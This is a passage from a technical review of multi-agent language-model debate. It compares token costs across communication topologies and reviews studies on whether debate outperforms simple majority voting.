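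There is less direct evidence on the number of agents. *HCP-MAD* (2026) varied the number and found that using more than two debaters took significantly more tokens for comparable accuracy. The totals given here for groups of ten or fifty are calculated from the formula. If each agent reads only a few others, as in Wang and colleagues' work, the formula no longer squares the number of agents.

### Shorter messages

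Agents read less if each adds a summary of s tokens to its answer and the others read only the summaries. In each round, the agents then read n(p + ns) tokens and write n(m + s). With 100-token summaries, fifty agents read 260,000 tokens instead of 1,260,000, but the number of tokens read still grows with the square of n. A single digest of all the answers would avoid this. One extra model call reads the question and all the answers and writes a digest of, for instance, 1,000 tokens, and the fifty agents then read only the question and the digest. The total reading is 85,200 tokens per round, but any mistake or omission in the digest reaches every agent.

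Wu and colleagues measured the effect of summarising the debate after every round. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter model, summarising reduced the input from 59,200 tokens to 18,000. In their figures, debates with summaries take about 6% longer, because the model has to write the summaries before the next round can begin. However, the times seem to be estimates, because for all four models a debate takes 1.10 times as long on MATH, a set of competition problems, as on GSM8K, to within rounding, and separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely.

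Accuracy was slightly higher with summaries in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. But the full-text debate had to cut off part of its history in round five, so this doesn't show that summaries lose nothing. A summary can still leave out the step that would have shown another agent its mistake. The accuracy figures also need caution because the paper gives two very different MATH scores, 46.8% and 76.3%, for what appears to be the same configuration of its own method, which turns the debate history into images.

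Other methods select text instead of rewriting it. *Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning* (2025) keeps the parts of other agents' answers that receive the most attention inside the model, and extends them to complete phrases so the text stays readable. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of dropping whole answers. When the model judged each answer and discarded those it marked wrong, total token use typically rose by 13% to 41%, because the judging used more tokens than the shorter prompts saved. When a program kept only the least surprising answer, according to the model's own probabilities, the total fell by about 30%, close to the 34% the formula predicts. The effect on accuracy depended on the model. On MATH, a model specialised in mathematics scored nine points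 higher than in ordinary debate, while on GSM8K a general model dropped from 91.8% to 89.0%, a difference within the variation between runs.

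## Who should read whose answers in a large group?

All-to-all debate requires much more reading as the group grows because every agent reads every answer. Agents can read fewer answers, but then someone has to decide whose answers each agent reads. Two agents must read each other's answers to debate, so there is no choice to make. With three, one agent can relay information between the other two. Four is the smallest group in which every agent can read two others' answers and still leave one unread.

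Motger and colleagues found a fully connected topology in 72.2% of the debate designs they reviewed. That figure includes two-agent debates, where no other topology is possible.

### Ways to connect fifty agents

A *link* here means that one agent reads another's latest answer. If a topology has L links per round, the group reads

np + (n + L)m

tokens in that round, because each agent reads the question, its own last answer and one more answer for each link. In all-to-all debate L is n(n − 1), which gives the formula from the previous section.

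In a ring, each agent reads the neighbour on either side. With random peers, each agent reads two others, which a program picks at random every round. In a star, one agent (the hub) reads everyone, and everyone else reads only the hub. In a binary tree, each agent exchanges answers with one agent above it and up to two below. In a chain, the agents write one after another and each reads only the one before. With subgroups, the agents in each group debate, all reading one another, and then read a short summary of what each group concluded.

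The table compares these arrangements for fifty agents, again with a 200-token question and 500-token answers. The subgroup arrangement has ten groups of five, with 100-token summaries. A revision round is any round after the first.

| Topology | Links per round | Tokens read per round | Revision rounds until one answer can reach everyone | Tokens read by then | Most damaging failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
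| All-to-all | 2,450 | 1,260,000 | 1 | 1,260,000 | No single agent, but a wrong answer reaches everyone at once |
| Ring | 100 | 85,000 | 25 | 2,125,000 | Two agents in different places, which splits the ring |
| Two random peers | 100 | 85,000 | About 6 | About 510,000 | No fixed weak point |
| Star | 98 | 84,000 | 2 | 168,000 | The hub |
| Binary tree | 98 | 84,000 | 10 | 840,000 | The root |
| Chain | 49, one at a time | 34,500 for the whole chain | 49, and only for the first agent's answer | 34,500 | An early error, which all later agents inherit |
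| Ten subgroups | 200, then summaries | 135,000, then 110,000 | 2 | 245,000 | A bad summary, which misrepresents five agents |

The star uses few tokens in total, but the hub has to read 25,200 tokens while the others read 1,200 each, and everything the group learns has to fit into the hub's one answer. When agents read random peers, the group needs only about six rounds because answers spread faster as more agents have them. An agent that lacks an answer gets it unless both of its peers lack it too, which becomes unlikely once a good part of the group has it.

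The round counts are best cases, because a relayed idea can get lost at each rewrite. If an idea had a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have about a 28% chance of surviving 25.

### When a ring is cheaper

In the ring of fifty, each agent reads the question and three answers, or 1,700 tokens, so the group reads 85,000 tokens per round. That is about a fifteenth of the 1,260,000 it would read in an all-to-all round. But an answer takes 25 rounds to reach every agent in the ring, and by then the group has read 2,125,000 tokens. The group reads less than in a single all-to-all round only if it stops within 14 rounds, when an answer can have reached 29 of the 50 agents.

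Including the cost of writing makes the comparison worse for the ring, because all fifty agents write a new answer every round. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a ring round costs 21 cents and an all-to-all round costs $1.39, so the ring is cheaper than a single all-to-all round only if it runs for six rounds or fewer. With the shared prompt order and caching discount described earlier, reading costs less in one all-to-all round than in two ring rounds.

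A ring therefore saves money only if the debate ends before answers have spread fully. Ending early need not hurt accuracy, because an answer takes 25 rounds to spread fully only when a single agent starts with it. If a third of the agents, placed at random, start with the right answer, about 87% of agents have a correct answer within two steps, counting their own.

### Sparse debate

Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, tested this idea with six agents. Depending on the topology, each agent read the answers of five, four, three or two others. With two, the agents formed a ring. Every topology began from the same first-round answers, so none could benefit from better starting answers. The main tests used GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from GSM8K and 100 from one type of algebra problem in MATH.

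| Others that each agent reads | Algebra accuracy (%) | Input tokens saved | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (all-to-all) | 64.0 | – | 84.5 | – |
| 4 | 67.5 | 14.6% | 83.5 | 12.7% |
| 3 | 63.0 | 29.2% | 86.5 | 29.1% |
| 2 (ring) | 66.0 | 41.5% | 84.5 | 43.6% |

A majority vote without debate scored 60.0% and 80.0%. Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily as links are removed, so the results give more support to sparse debate being no worse than to the paper's claim that it is sometimes better. The token savings are much more reliable. With the example's lengths, the formula predicts that a ring of six models reads 47% fewer tokens than an all-to-all group.

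The pattern held on mathematics problems with images, using GPT-4o, and on a task where agents judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or harmless, using GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. On GSM8K, four agents scored 81.7% when each read all the others' answers and 82.7% when connected in a ring. The researchers also opened each link with a fixed probability, and GSM8K accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 84.5%, with all the savings coming from fewer links.

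To explain why fewer links did no harm, Li and colleagues gave an agent two to five ready-made solutions and varied how many were right. Extra solutions helped when most were right and misled the agent when most were wrong. This test covered only three questions, so it is more of an illustration than an explanation. (The section "Do more debaters give better answers?" returns to conformity.)

Sparse groups also took more rounds to agree. Li and colleagues considered this an advantage because it leaves more time for correction. In a debate that runs until everyone agrees, the extra rounds would cancel part of the saving.

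An agent's position matters when the agents differ in ability. Li and colleagues put one GPT-3.5 agent and five weaker Mistral 7B agents in a star network and had them judge harmlessness. Accuracy was 67.0% with GPT-3.5 as the hub and 65.8% with it at the edge. From the edge, the stronger agent's answer takes an extra round to reach the other edge agents because it has to pass through a weaker hub first. The gap of 1.2 points is not much larger than the reported uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.5 points.

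### GroupDebate

*GroupDebate* (2024) takes the subgroup approach.

1. A program divides the agents into groups at random, and every agent answers alone.
2. For the rest of the stage, agents read and revise only within their group. A stage usually has two rounds, including the one that opens it.
3. At the end of the stage, a model call condenses each group's answers into a summary of at most 80 words.
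4. Every agent opens the next stage by reading the summaries of all groups and writing a new answer. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.
5. After the last stage, all agents vote.

Agents have more answers to read when their groups are larger, but splitting them into more groups gives everyone more summaries to read. With n agents in g groups, T rounds and S stages, the amount of reading grows as n²T/g for answers and nSg for summaries. The two are equal when g = √(nT/S), which gives ten groups for fifty agents, four rounds and two stages. This assumes summaries are as long as answers. Shorter summaries would favour more groups.

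The main tests used GPT-3.5 with four to six agents and three or four rounds. With six agents and four rounds, GroupDebate cut the tokens per question from 27,590 to 15,823 on GSM8K and from 37,020 to 18,282 on MMLU. Accuracy rose from 90% to 92% on GSM8K and from 64% to 80% on MMLU. The advertised 25% gain is the relative increase on MMLU, equal to 16 percentage points.

The ordinary debate in this comparison made a separate summary for every agent after every round, so five agents debating for three rounds needed 25 model calls, against 17 for GroupDebate. Agents in the ordinary debate also kept all the old summaries in their prompts. When the researchers removed only the old summaries, token use fell and accuracy barely changed. Grouping saved more tokens than that, but part of the reported saving comes from dropping old summaries, which can be done without groups.

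A majority vote of 40 independent answers was a stronger baseline. On GSM8K it scored 90.1% with 9,380 tokens, and GroupDebate with five agents and three rounds scored 90.4% with 9,195. GroupDebate had by far its largest lead on MMLU, where it scored 78.3% and the vote scored 67.1%. The paper suggests that separate groups keep views diverse, but did not test this.

With eight agents and four rounds on MMLU, splitting the agents into four pairs used 10% fewer tokens than splitting them into two groups of four, and accuracy was 17% higher.

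The paper also includes a scaling study, one of the few direct measurements of how token use grows with group size. In ordinary debate with four rounds, going from one agent to eight multiplied tokens by 36 on GSM8K, 44 on arithmetic and 49 on MMLU. Linear growth would have multiplied them by 8 and quadratic growth by 64. With four agents, going from one round to four multiplied tokens by 17 to 29. In both kinds of debate, accuracy rose with the number of agents, but by less each time. It also rose with the number of rounds up to four, then fell with more rounds at every group size.

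### Are carefully chosen links better than random ones?

A program could learn which answers are worth reading. *Cut the Crap* (2024) introduced AgentPrune, which does this for existing multi-agent systems. It gives each possible link between agents a weight and adjusts the weights over some rounds of communication according to how well the group does on the task. It then removes the low-value links once, and the agents use the remaining links in later rounds. The method needs more than three agents and more links than a chain has, since otherwise there is little to remove. It reduces communication only in the rounds after pruning. The paper's main comparison used five agents based on GPT-4.

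Wang and colleagues asked in 2026 whether such control is worth the trouble. Their simplest method has each agent read two different peers, chosen at random every round. An agent may meet the same peer again later, and the choice ignores what anyone has answered. Against it they set:

- a ring
- a mix of one fixed neighbour and one random distant agent
- a controller that switches between these patterns according to how much the agents disagree
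- an adaptation of AgentPrune that learns its links from separate practice questions

Every method used eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, each of which read two answers. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge.

| Method | Rounds | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 14 | 76.3 | 57,300 |
| One neighbour, one random agent | 14 | 77.1 | 57,500 |
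| Two random peers | 14 | 76.9 | 57,400 |
| Controller guided by disagreement | 14 | 76.5 | 57,300 |
| Learned links, AgentPrune style | 14 | 76.3 | 57,600 |
| Two random peers | 3 | 77.3 | 12,400 |
| Two random peers, stop when the majority is stable | Varies | 76.1 | 13,800 |
| Two random peers, stop when disagreement is also low | Varies | 77.2 | 18,600 |

The five methods that ran for 14 rounds scored within a point of one another, which is less than the noise. One three-round method scored 43.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in one set of runs and 48.7% in another. The learned links did best on one benchmark and worst on another. These results show that a learned topology should have to beat a random one with the same number of links. AgentPrune may still work in its original setting, which had different agents and tasks.

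The token saving noted in the previous section came entirely from stopping at round three. After two revision rounds with random peers, an answer can have reached about six of the eight agents on average, so the group did not need every answer to reach all eight. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna on three of the benchmarks. Stopping early saved tokens every time but sometimes reduced accuracy. With GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.3%.

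The tables contain no all-to-all debate. By the formula, a group of eight agents reads 13,600 tokens per round if each agent reads two peers' answers and 33,600 if each reads everyone else's, so fewer links should have saved tokens too. It is still unclear how the two setups would compare in accuracy at this size.

### Rules for stopping early

A fixed limit is the simplest rule. Rules that react to the debate are meant to end easy questions sooner and give hard ones more time. Wang and colleagues measured the state of the debate with

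U = (spread of answers) ÷ 2 + (share of agents that just changed their answer) ÷ 2

The spread is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, so it is 0 when all agents agree and 1 when all eight differ. If seven agents agree and one of the eight has just changed its answer, U is 0.15. The debate stops when the leading answer has stayed the same and U has been below one third in two successive revision rounds.

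This adaptive rule can't end a debate before round three, because it needs two revision rounds to judge. A fixed limit of three rounds therefore never takes more rounds, so the adaptive rule would be worth using only if it improved accuracy, and it did not. The rule also measures stability, not correctness. If the group splits four against four and no model changes its answer, U is 0.17, and the rule treats the deadlock as stable.

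Many debates stop when all agents agree. Motger and colleagues found consensus in 20.6% of the 97 designs that specify how the final answer emerges, usually with a cap on rounds. Li and colleagues observed that agents hardly ever change their answers after everyone has agreed, so stopping then loses little. But full agreement gets harder as the group grows. If each agent independently held the group's answer 95% of the time, eight agents would all agree in 66% of rounds and fifty in 8%. A threshold such as 90% agreement suits a large group better.

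### One leader that asks for help only when unsure

A group can also skip debate. Yoa and colleagues designed LASE, a method in which one agent leads and consults others one at a time.

1. The leader answers alone. A program checks the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of the final answer. If they show enough confidence, that answer stands.
2. If not, a second agent attacks the solution as a devil's advocate, and the leader revises it.
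3. If the leader is still unsure, a third agent gives hints, and the leader revises again.
4. If that fails too, a fourth agent gives advice as an expert before a last revision.

The helpers may not state a final answer. All four agents are copies of one model with different instructions. The method needs access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

Yoa and colleagues used six benchmarks, including a set of 500 competition problems. On those problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, LASE scored 87.2% using 1,100 tokens per question. The seven-agent vote and the three-agent debate scored 86.4% and 74.8%, using about five and eleven times as many tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini, all methods scored between 73.0% (a single agent) and 74.2% (LASE). With the much weaker Llama-3-8B, LASE scored 32.9%, the vote 31.8% and the debate 24.1%, which was below the single agent's 25.7%.

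Most of the saving comes from questions that never reach a second agent. With GPT-4.1-mini, the leader asked for help on about 23% of the competition problems. The other 77% kept the leader's first answer, so the whole gain of 1.2 points over a single agent came from that 23%, where accuracy must have risen by about five points. Each problem in that 23% used roughly 3,500 additional tokens.

LASE's lead over ordinary voting is small when the two use nearly the same number of tokens. Five separate LASE runs followed by a vote scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, while the ordinary vote of seven scored 86.4% with 5,200, a difference of eight questions out of 500.

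LASE's weak point is that it never checks the answers its leader is most confident in. In a pooled sample from both main models, 14.5% of these answers were incorrect. Yoa and colleagues defend skipping these checks as a deliberate trade-off, because helpers built on the same model often share the leader's blind spots. In other cases, the helper found the flaw and the leader acknowledged it but still could not work out the right answer.

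They also prove that selective consultation improves accuracy, assuming that the leader does better by a fixed margin whenever it sees a helpful reply and no worse otherwise. The conclusion follows almost immediately from those assumptions, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the experiments.

LASE uses at most two links per consultation, however many agents are available, because the other agents stay idle. By comparison, fifty agents debating all-to-all use 2,450 links per round. LASE is thus mainly a way to avoid a large debate. Yoa and colleagues suggest replacing the single helper with a small group as future work.

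None of the tests in this section used more than eight agents, so the figures for fifty are calculations.

| Work | Agents | Models | Tasks | Where the saving came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6, with a further test of 4 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, mathematics with images, judging chatbot replies | Fewer links |
| *GroupDebate* | 4 to 6, and up to 8 in further tests | GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU, MATH | Fewer links, fewer summaries, forgetting old text |
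| *Cut the Crap* | 5 in the main comparison | GPT-4 | Six benchmarks | Fewer links after pruning |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | GPT-4o-mini and three other GPT models | Five benchmarks | Fewer rounds |
| Yoa and colleagues | Up to 4, consulted one at a time | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3-8B | Six benchmarks | No debate on most questions, few links on the rest |

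## Do more debaters give better answers?

A larger group can give better answers even without debate, because the majority answer is often more accurate than individual members' answers. Measuring what debate adds therefore requires knowing how well voting alone does.

Suppose a question has two options and each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. With three agents, the majority is right if all three are right (21.6%) or exactly two are (43.2%), which makes 64.8%. A majority vote of eleven agents is right 75.3% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, adding agents makes the majority less accurate, and a vote of eleven is right 24.7% of the time.

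When agents vote among more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most common one. If five agents each have a 40% chance of picking the right answer and a 20% chance of picking each of three wrong ones, their vote is right 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that the accuracy of a vote approaches 100% as the group grows, if the agents answer independently and are more likely to give the right answer than any one wrong answer.

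### Shared errors limit the gain

Real agents tend to fail on the same questions. The correlation r between two agents is 0 if one agent's mistake tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The vote share of n agents with correlation r fluctuates as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. Eleven agents at r = 0.5 therefore count as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand still count as slightly less than 2. The limit is 1/r, so at r = 0.1 no group counts as more than ten.

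The formula gives how much the vote share varies, but the accuracy of the vote also depends on how the agents' errors overlap. In the simplest case with r = 0.5, all agents give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half. Eleven agents that are each right 60% of the time then reach 67.7% by voting, and an unlimited number would reach 80%.

Copies of one model are likely to share errors. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a study of confidence and diversity, the debaters have identical parameters and differ only through random sampling. Measurements in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) suggest that how much shared errors reduce accuracy depends on the task. On MMLU, a single GPT-4o-mini agent scored 82.6%. Three such agents with independent errors would get at least 92% by voting, but their actual vote scored 81.4%.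 On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76.4% with one copy of Llama-3.1-8B to 87.6% with three, about as much as independent errors would allow. This is probably because calculation mistakes vary between attempts, while a model that lacks a fact lacks it in every attempt.

### One right agent and four wrong ones

Reading other agents' answers can help an agent find its mistake, but it can also lead the agent to give up a right answer. Suppose that on the concert problem from the first section, where the right answer is 40, one of five agents answers 40 and the other four answer 38. A vote at this point would choose 38 by four to one. In round two, the agent that answered 40 reads four solutions that all give 38.

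The right answer, 40, needs three supporters to win. Suppose, for illustration, that each wrong agent has a 20% chance of switching to 40, and the one agent that starts with 40 has a 50% chance of keeping it. The right answer then wins about 10% of the time, compared with 18% if that agent always kept its answer.

Debate can't make the vote worse in this case, because the vote was already wrong. But if the lone agent gives in, the group may lose its only right solution. If agents read only the latest answers, that solution no longer appears in any prompt in round three, and some agent would have to find it again.

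A majority vote is less reliable when the right answer has only a narrow majority and agents may change sides. If three agents are right and two are wrong, the vote gives the right answer. If each agent then has a 20% chance of changing sides, the right answer keeps its majority only about 65% of the time.

Neither situation can occur with two agents, because a right agent then faces at most one wrong agent, which is not a majority. In the two-agent concert debate, the agent that abandoned 40 did so in response to a single argument. A two-agent experiment can show how easily one argument changes an answer, but not the effect of several agents agreeing.

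Wynn and colleagues found that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and became less likely to do so as more agents shared it. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers far more often than either GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, or Mistral-7B, the weakest. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers and should maximise it did not significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

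Because all agents revise at the same time, they can also swap positions. In an example from *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), three agents answer a common-sense question with B, E and B, then switch to E, B and E after reading one another's responses. The majority moves from B to E although each agent was only trying to accommodate the others. *HCP-MAD* also gives swapped answers and persistent deadlock as reasons further rounds were unnecessary.

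### Right to wrong, wrong to right

Let a be the share of agents that are right before a revision, g the fraction of right answers that agents give up, and c the fraction of wrong answers that they correct. Afterwards the share is

a(1 − g) + (1 − a)c

and this is an improvement only if (1 − a)c is larger than ag. If agents start at 80%, they must correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they give up right ones. If they start at 40%, two thirds of that rate is enough. Debate therefore has more to lose on easy questions.

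Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, each a different combination of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, and when answers changed, more went from right to wrong than the reverse. Some agents kept a right answer through the first revision and dropped it in the second. Two rounds of revision gave lower accuracy than a vote on the first answers for all ten groups on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life), seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Many of these drops are within the margins of error, but the largest, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on MMLU, was from 40.0% to 28.0%.

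In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, corrections outnumbered harmful changes in every case. Groups of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from round one, compared with 42.9% for groups of copies of the same model. Most of these corrections happened the first time the agents read one another's answers.

The two studies used different models, and their prompts may also explain part of the conflict. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that results also depend on the debate method. Three methods that give agents distinct roles corrected many of a single agent's wrong answers but also made many of its right answers wrong. Du and colleagues' method did less of both. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen design decisions in any debate and consider comparisons between studies unreliable when papers don't state them.

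### More agents and more rounds

Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds in most of their 2023 tests to save money, but reported that adding agents and rounds improved performance further. Later results are less consistent.

| Work | Agents compared | Effect of more agents on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three and more | Rose |
| *GroupDebate* | 1 to 8 | Rose, by less each time |
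| Choi and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Generally rose |
| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | 3 to 9 | Mostly flat or lower, with one steady rise on GSM8K |
| *HCP-MAD* | Varying numbers of voters in the last stage | Best with five on MMLU and seven on the harder GPQA |

Answers may improve with more agents even if debate doesn't help, because larger groups also cast more votes. Choi and colleagues suspect that the extra votes explain most of the improvement in their experiment.

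Extra rounds add little after the first exchange. In a test of ten mixed groups, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports accuracy of 84.6% after one round and 87.2% after two, with no further gain up to round five. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell after the second round. In Wang and colleagues' fourteen-round debates, accuracy was close to its peak between rounds two and five.

### Debate against voting

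Choi and colleagues compared debate among five agents with a majority vote on the same agents' first answers. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments of chatbot replies. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
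| All-to-all debate, two revision rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| All-to-all debate, three revision rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| All-to-all debate, five revision rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, two revision rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, two revision rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

With the 200-token question and 500-token answers used earlier, a debate with five agents and two revision rounds takes 35,500 tokens, and the vote takes 3,500. Debate scored lower on average than the vote despite using about ten times as many tokens.

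Arithmetic distorts the Qwen average. On that benchmark, the vote got 99% and the all-to-all debate got 76%, below a single agent's 81%. Without arithmetic, the vote and the debate with two revision rounds both average about 73%, and debate is slightly ahead on four of the six remaining benchmarks. With Llama, the vote scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, adjusting the methods to about six model calls each. They compared these methods with a single agent given only the question, a single agent told to think step by step, and a vote among several step-by-step answers. No debate method beat the step-by-step agent in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, the vote got 82.1%, the step-by-step agent 80.7%, the debate method of Du and colleagues 74.7%,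 and the agent given only the question 65.3%. Debate would have looked much better if that last agent had been the only baseline. Part of the gap between the debate and the two step-by-step baselines comes from the debate's prompts, which did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Adding that instruction consistently improved debates.

The early results of Du and colleagues changed in a similar way when they counted more answers in the vote. In their 2023 version, voting scored 69.0% on arithmetic, about thirteen points behind debate. The later version, described in the first section, used six voters, and the gap shrank to seven points.

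*Beyond Symmetric Agents* compares three agents debating for three rounds with nine independent answers, so each method produces nine answers. The difference was indistinguishable from zero on mathematics, GSM8K and MMLU. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gives both methods the same budget ceiling and reports a slight average lead for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out. A program given only three initial answers could identify questions where debate was safe, but not those where it was useful.

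Agents can also reconsider their own answers instead of debating. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) finds that agents correcting themselves on their own do better than copies of one model in an unguided debate. Nguyen and colleagues also cite studies in which self-correction or one long chain of reasoning matched or beat debate at the same budget.

### Why the average agent may not improve

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

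Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that it is right 60% of the time. In a group of five, it sees three right answers and two wrong ones on average, counting its own. Adding these to its weights gives expected weights of 6 and 4, so it is still right 60% of the time. This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but the average accuracy stays the same. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents was nearly flat across rounds.

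Debate can make a group's vote less accurate even when its agents' average accuracy stays the same. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If they copy one another until they all agree, and their average accuracy is still 60%, the group is also right only 60% of the time, because the vote's advantage came from their independence.

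The explanation's weak point is its assumption that agents count answers without judging the arguments behind them. If agents could recognise a good argument, their accuracy would rise. Du and colleagues' test from the first section suggests that arguments matter, because accuracy fell when agents saw only one another's final answers. The theorem is therefore best read as describing agents that are no better than chance at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

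Choi and colleagues also tested ways to bias debate toward correct answers. In one, a program with access to the right answers stopped agents from abandoning them. After five revision rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 71% to 82.9%, which shows how much preventing harmful changes could help. The realistic versions relied on the majority answer instead. Under one rule, agents kept an answer that matched the previous majority, and under the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules brought debate with two revision rounds up to about 76.3%, just below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

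### Where debate has an advantage

Zhang, Cui and colleagues chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B each time an agent wrote. With the debate method of Du and colleagues, average accuracy was 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone, 69.9% for Llama alone and 76.7% for the mixture. The improvement came mostly from questions that only one of the models could solve. But by the paper's own scores, GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks when it answered once, step by step. There was also no vote among mixed models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from debate and how much from using two models.

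Debating with weaker models can lower accuracy. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents fell from 65.8% to 58.8% on MMLU after debate. A group of one GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Mistral agent improved from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Mixed groups make the most sense when the models are about equally good and fail on different questions.

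Giving copies of one model different personas is an easier way to vary a group. Choi and colleagues found that this helped debate on medical questions, where debate scored up to 84.2% and the vote scored 82.4%. On GSM8K, the vote still scored almost five points higher than the best debate.

All the comparisons above give every agent the same question and no private documents. If agents hold different facts, they need some form of communication, because a vote can't combine the facts. In Baquero and Brito's problems about Alice and Bob, an agent with half of the facts was right at most 5% of the time, and adding voters with the same half would hardly help. Zhang, Cui and colleagues suspect that standard benchmarks hide this advantage of communication, because most of the questions need only one piece of knowledge.

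A vote needs answers that match exactly, which rules out essays and summaries, but debate can still be used on them. Du and colleagues raised the accuracy of short biographies from 66.0% to 73.8% through debate. But when Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of news articles, the scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary, barely changed.

**Visible confidence.** Suppose a question has two options, and the lone right agent in a group of five is 95% sure of its answer while the other four are each 60% sure of theirs. If the agents are independent and their confidence is accurate, the lone agent's evidence gives odds of 19 to 1 for its answer, and the others' combined evidence gives odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, against it. An agent that only counted answers would side with the four, but one that could see these figures should side with the lone agent, whose answer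 has a 79% probability of being right.

This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* describes self-reported confidence as often poorly calibrated. In its debates, each agent saw the other agents' answers in order of stated confidence, and debate still did worse than isolated self-correction. Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe simple changes to confidence or diversity that outperformed ordinary debate, so the approach may still work with better confidence estimates.

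### Can very large groups agree?

The accuracy tests above used at most nine agents. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups of up to a thousand, but tested only whether they could agree. The agents chose between two meaningless labels, such as k and z, so there was no right answer.

1. Half of the agents start with each label.
2. A program picks an agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents and their labels.
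3. The agent names the label it wants to support, and the program updates the list.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until everyone agrees or the agents have had about ten turns each.

For nearly every model, the probability that an agent chose the first label followed the same curve:

P = ½ (tanh(βm) + 1)

Here m is the first label's lead as a share of the group, so a split of 30 to 20 among 50 agents gives m = 0.2. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At that split, an agent picks the leading label 60% of the time if β = 1 and 77% if β = 3.

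Complete agreement requires a larger β in a larger group. Even when almost everyone agrees, each agent chooses the other label with probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has about N · e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, which is less than one only if β exceeds ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2.0 for fifty agents and 3.5 for a thousand.

For most models, β fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which β drops below the threshold, and beyond it complete agreement takes impractically long. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have quite different limits.

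*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which re-examines these results, puts the threshold at β = 1 for every group size. The thresholds differ because they use different definitions of consensus. One label gains a lasting majority when β is above 1, while ½ ln N is the threshold for unanimity. With β = 2, a thousand agents would settle at about 98% support for one label, which is more than enough for a majority vote, but they would rarely, if ever, become unanimous.

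The two papers also disagree about why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* calls the critical size a limit of perception. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks as lists grew longer, and they connect the fall in β to the social setting in the prompt.

A large critical size is not evidence of good answers, because a model that reliably follows the majority will follow it even when the majority is wrong. The agents in this experiment also saw labels without arguments.

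### Is agreement a sign of a right answer?

People and programs often treat the share of agents that agree as a measure of confidence. If eleven independent agents, each right 60% of the time on a two-option question, all give the same answer, that answer has a 98.9% chance of being right. If ten of the agents copy the first, all eleven still agree, but their answer has only a 60% chance of being right.

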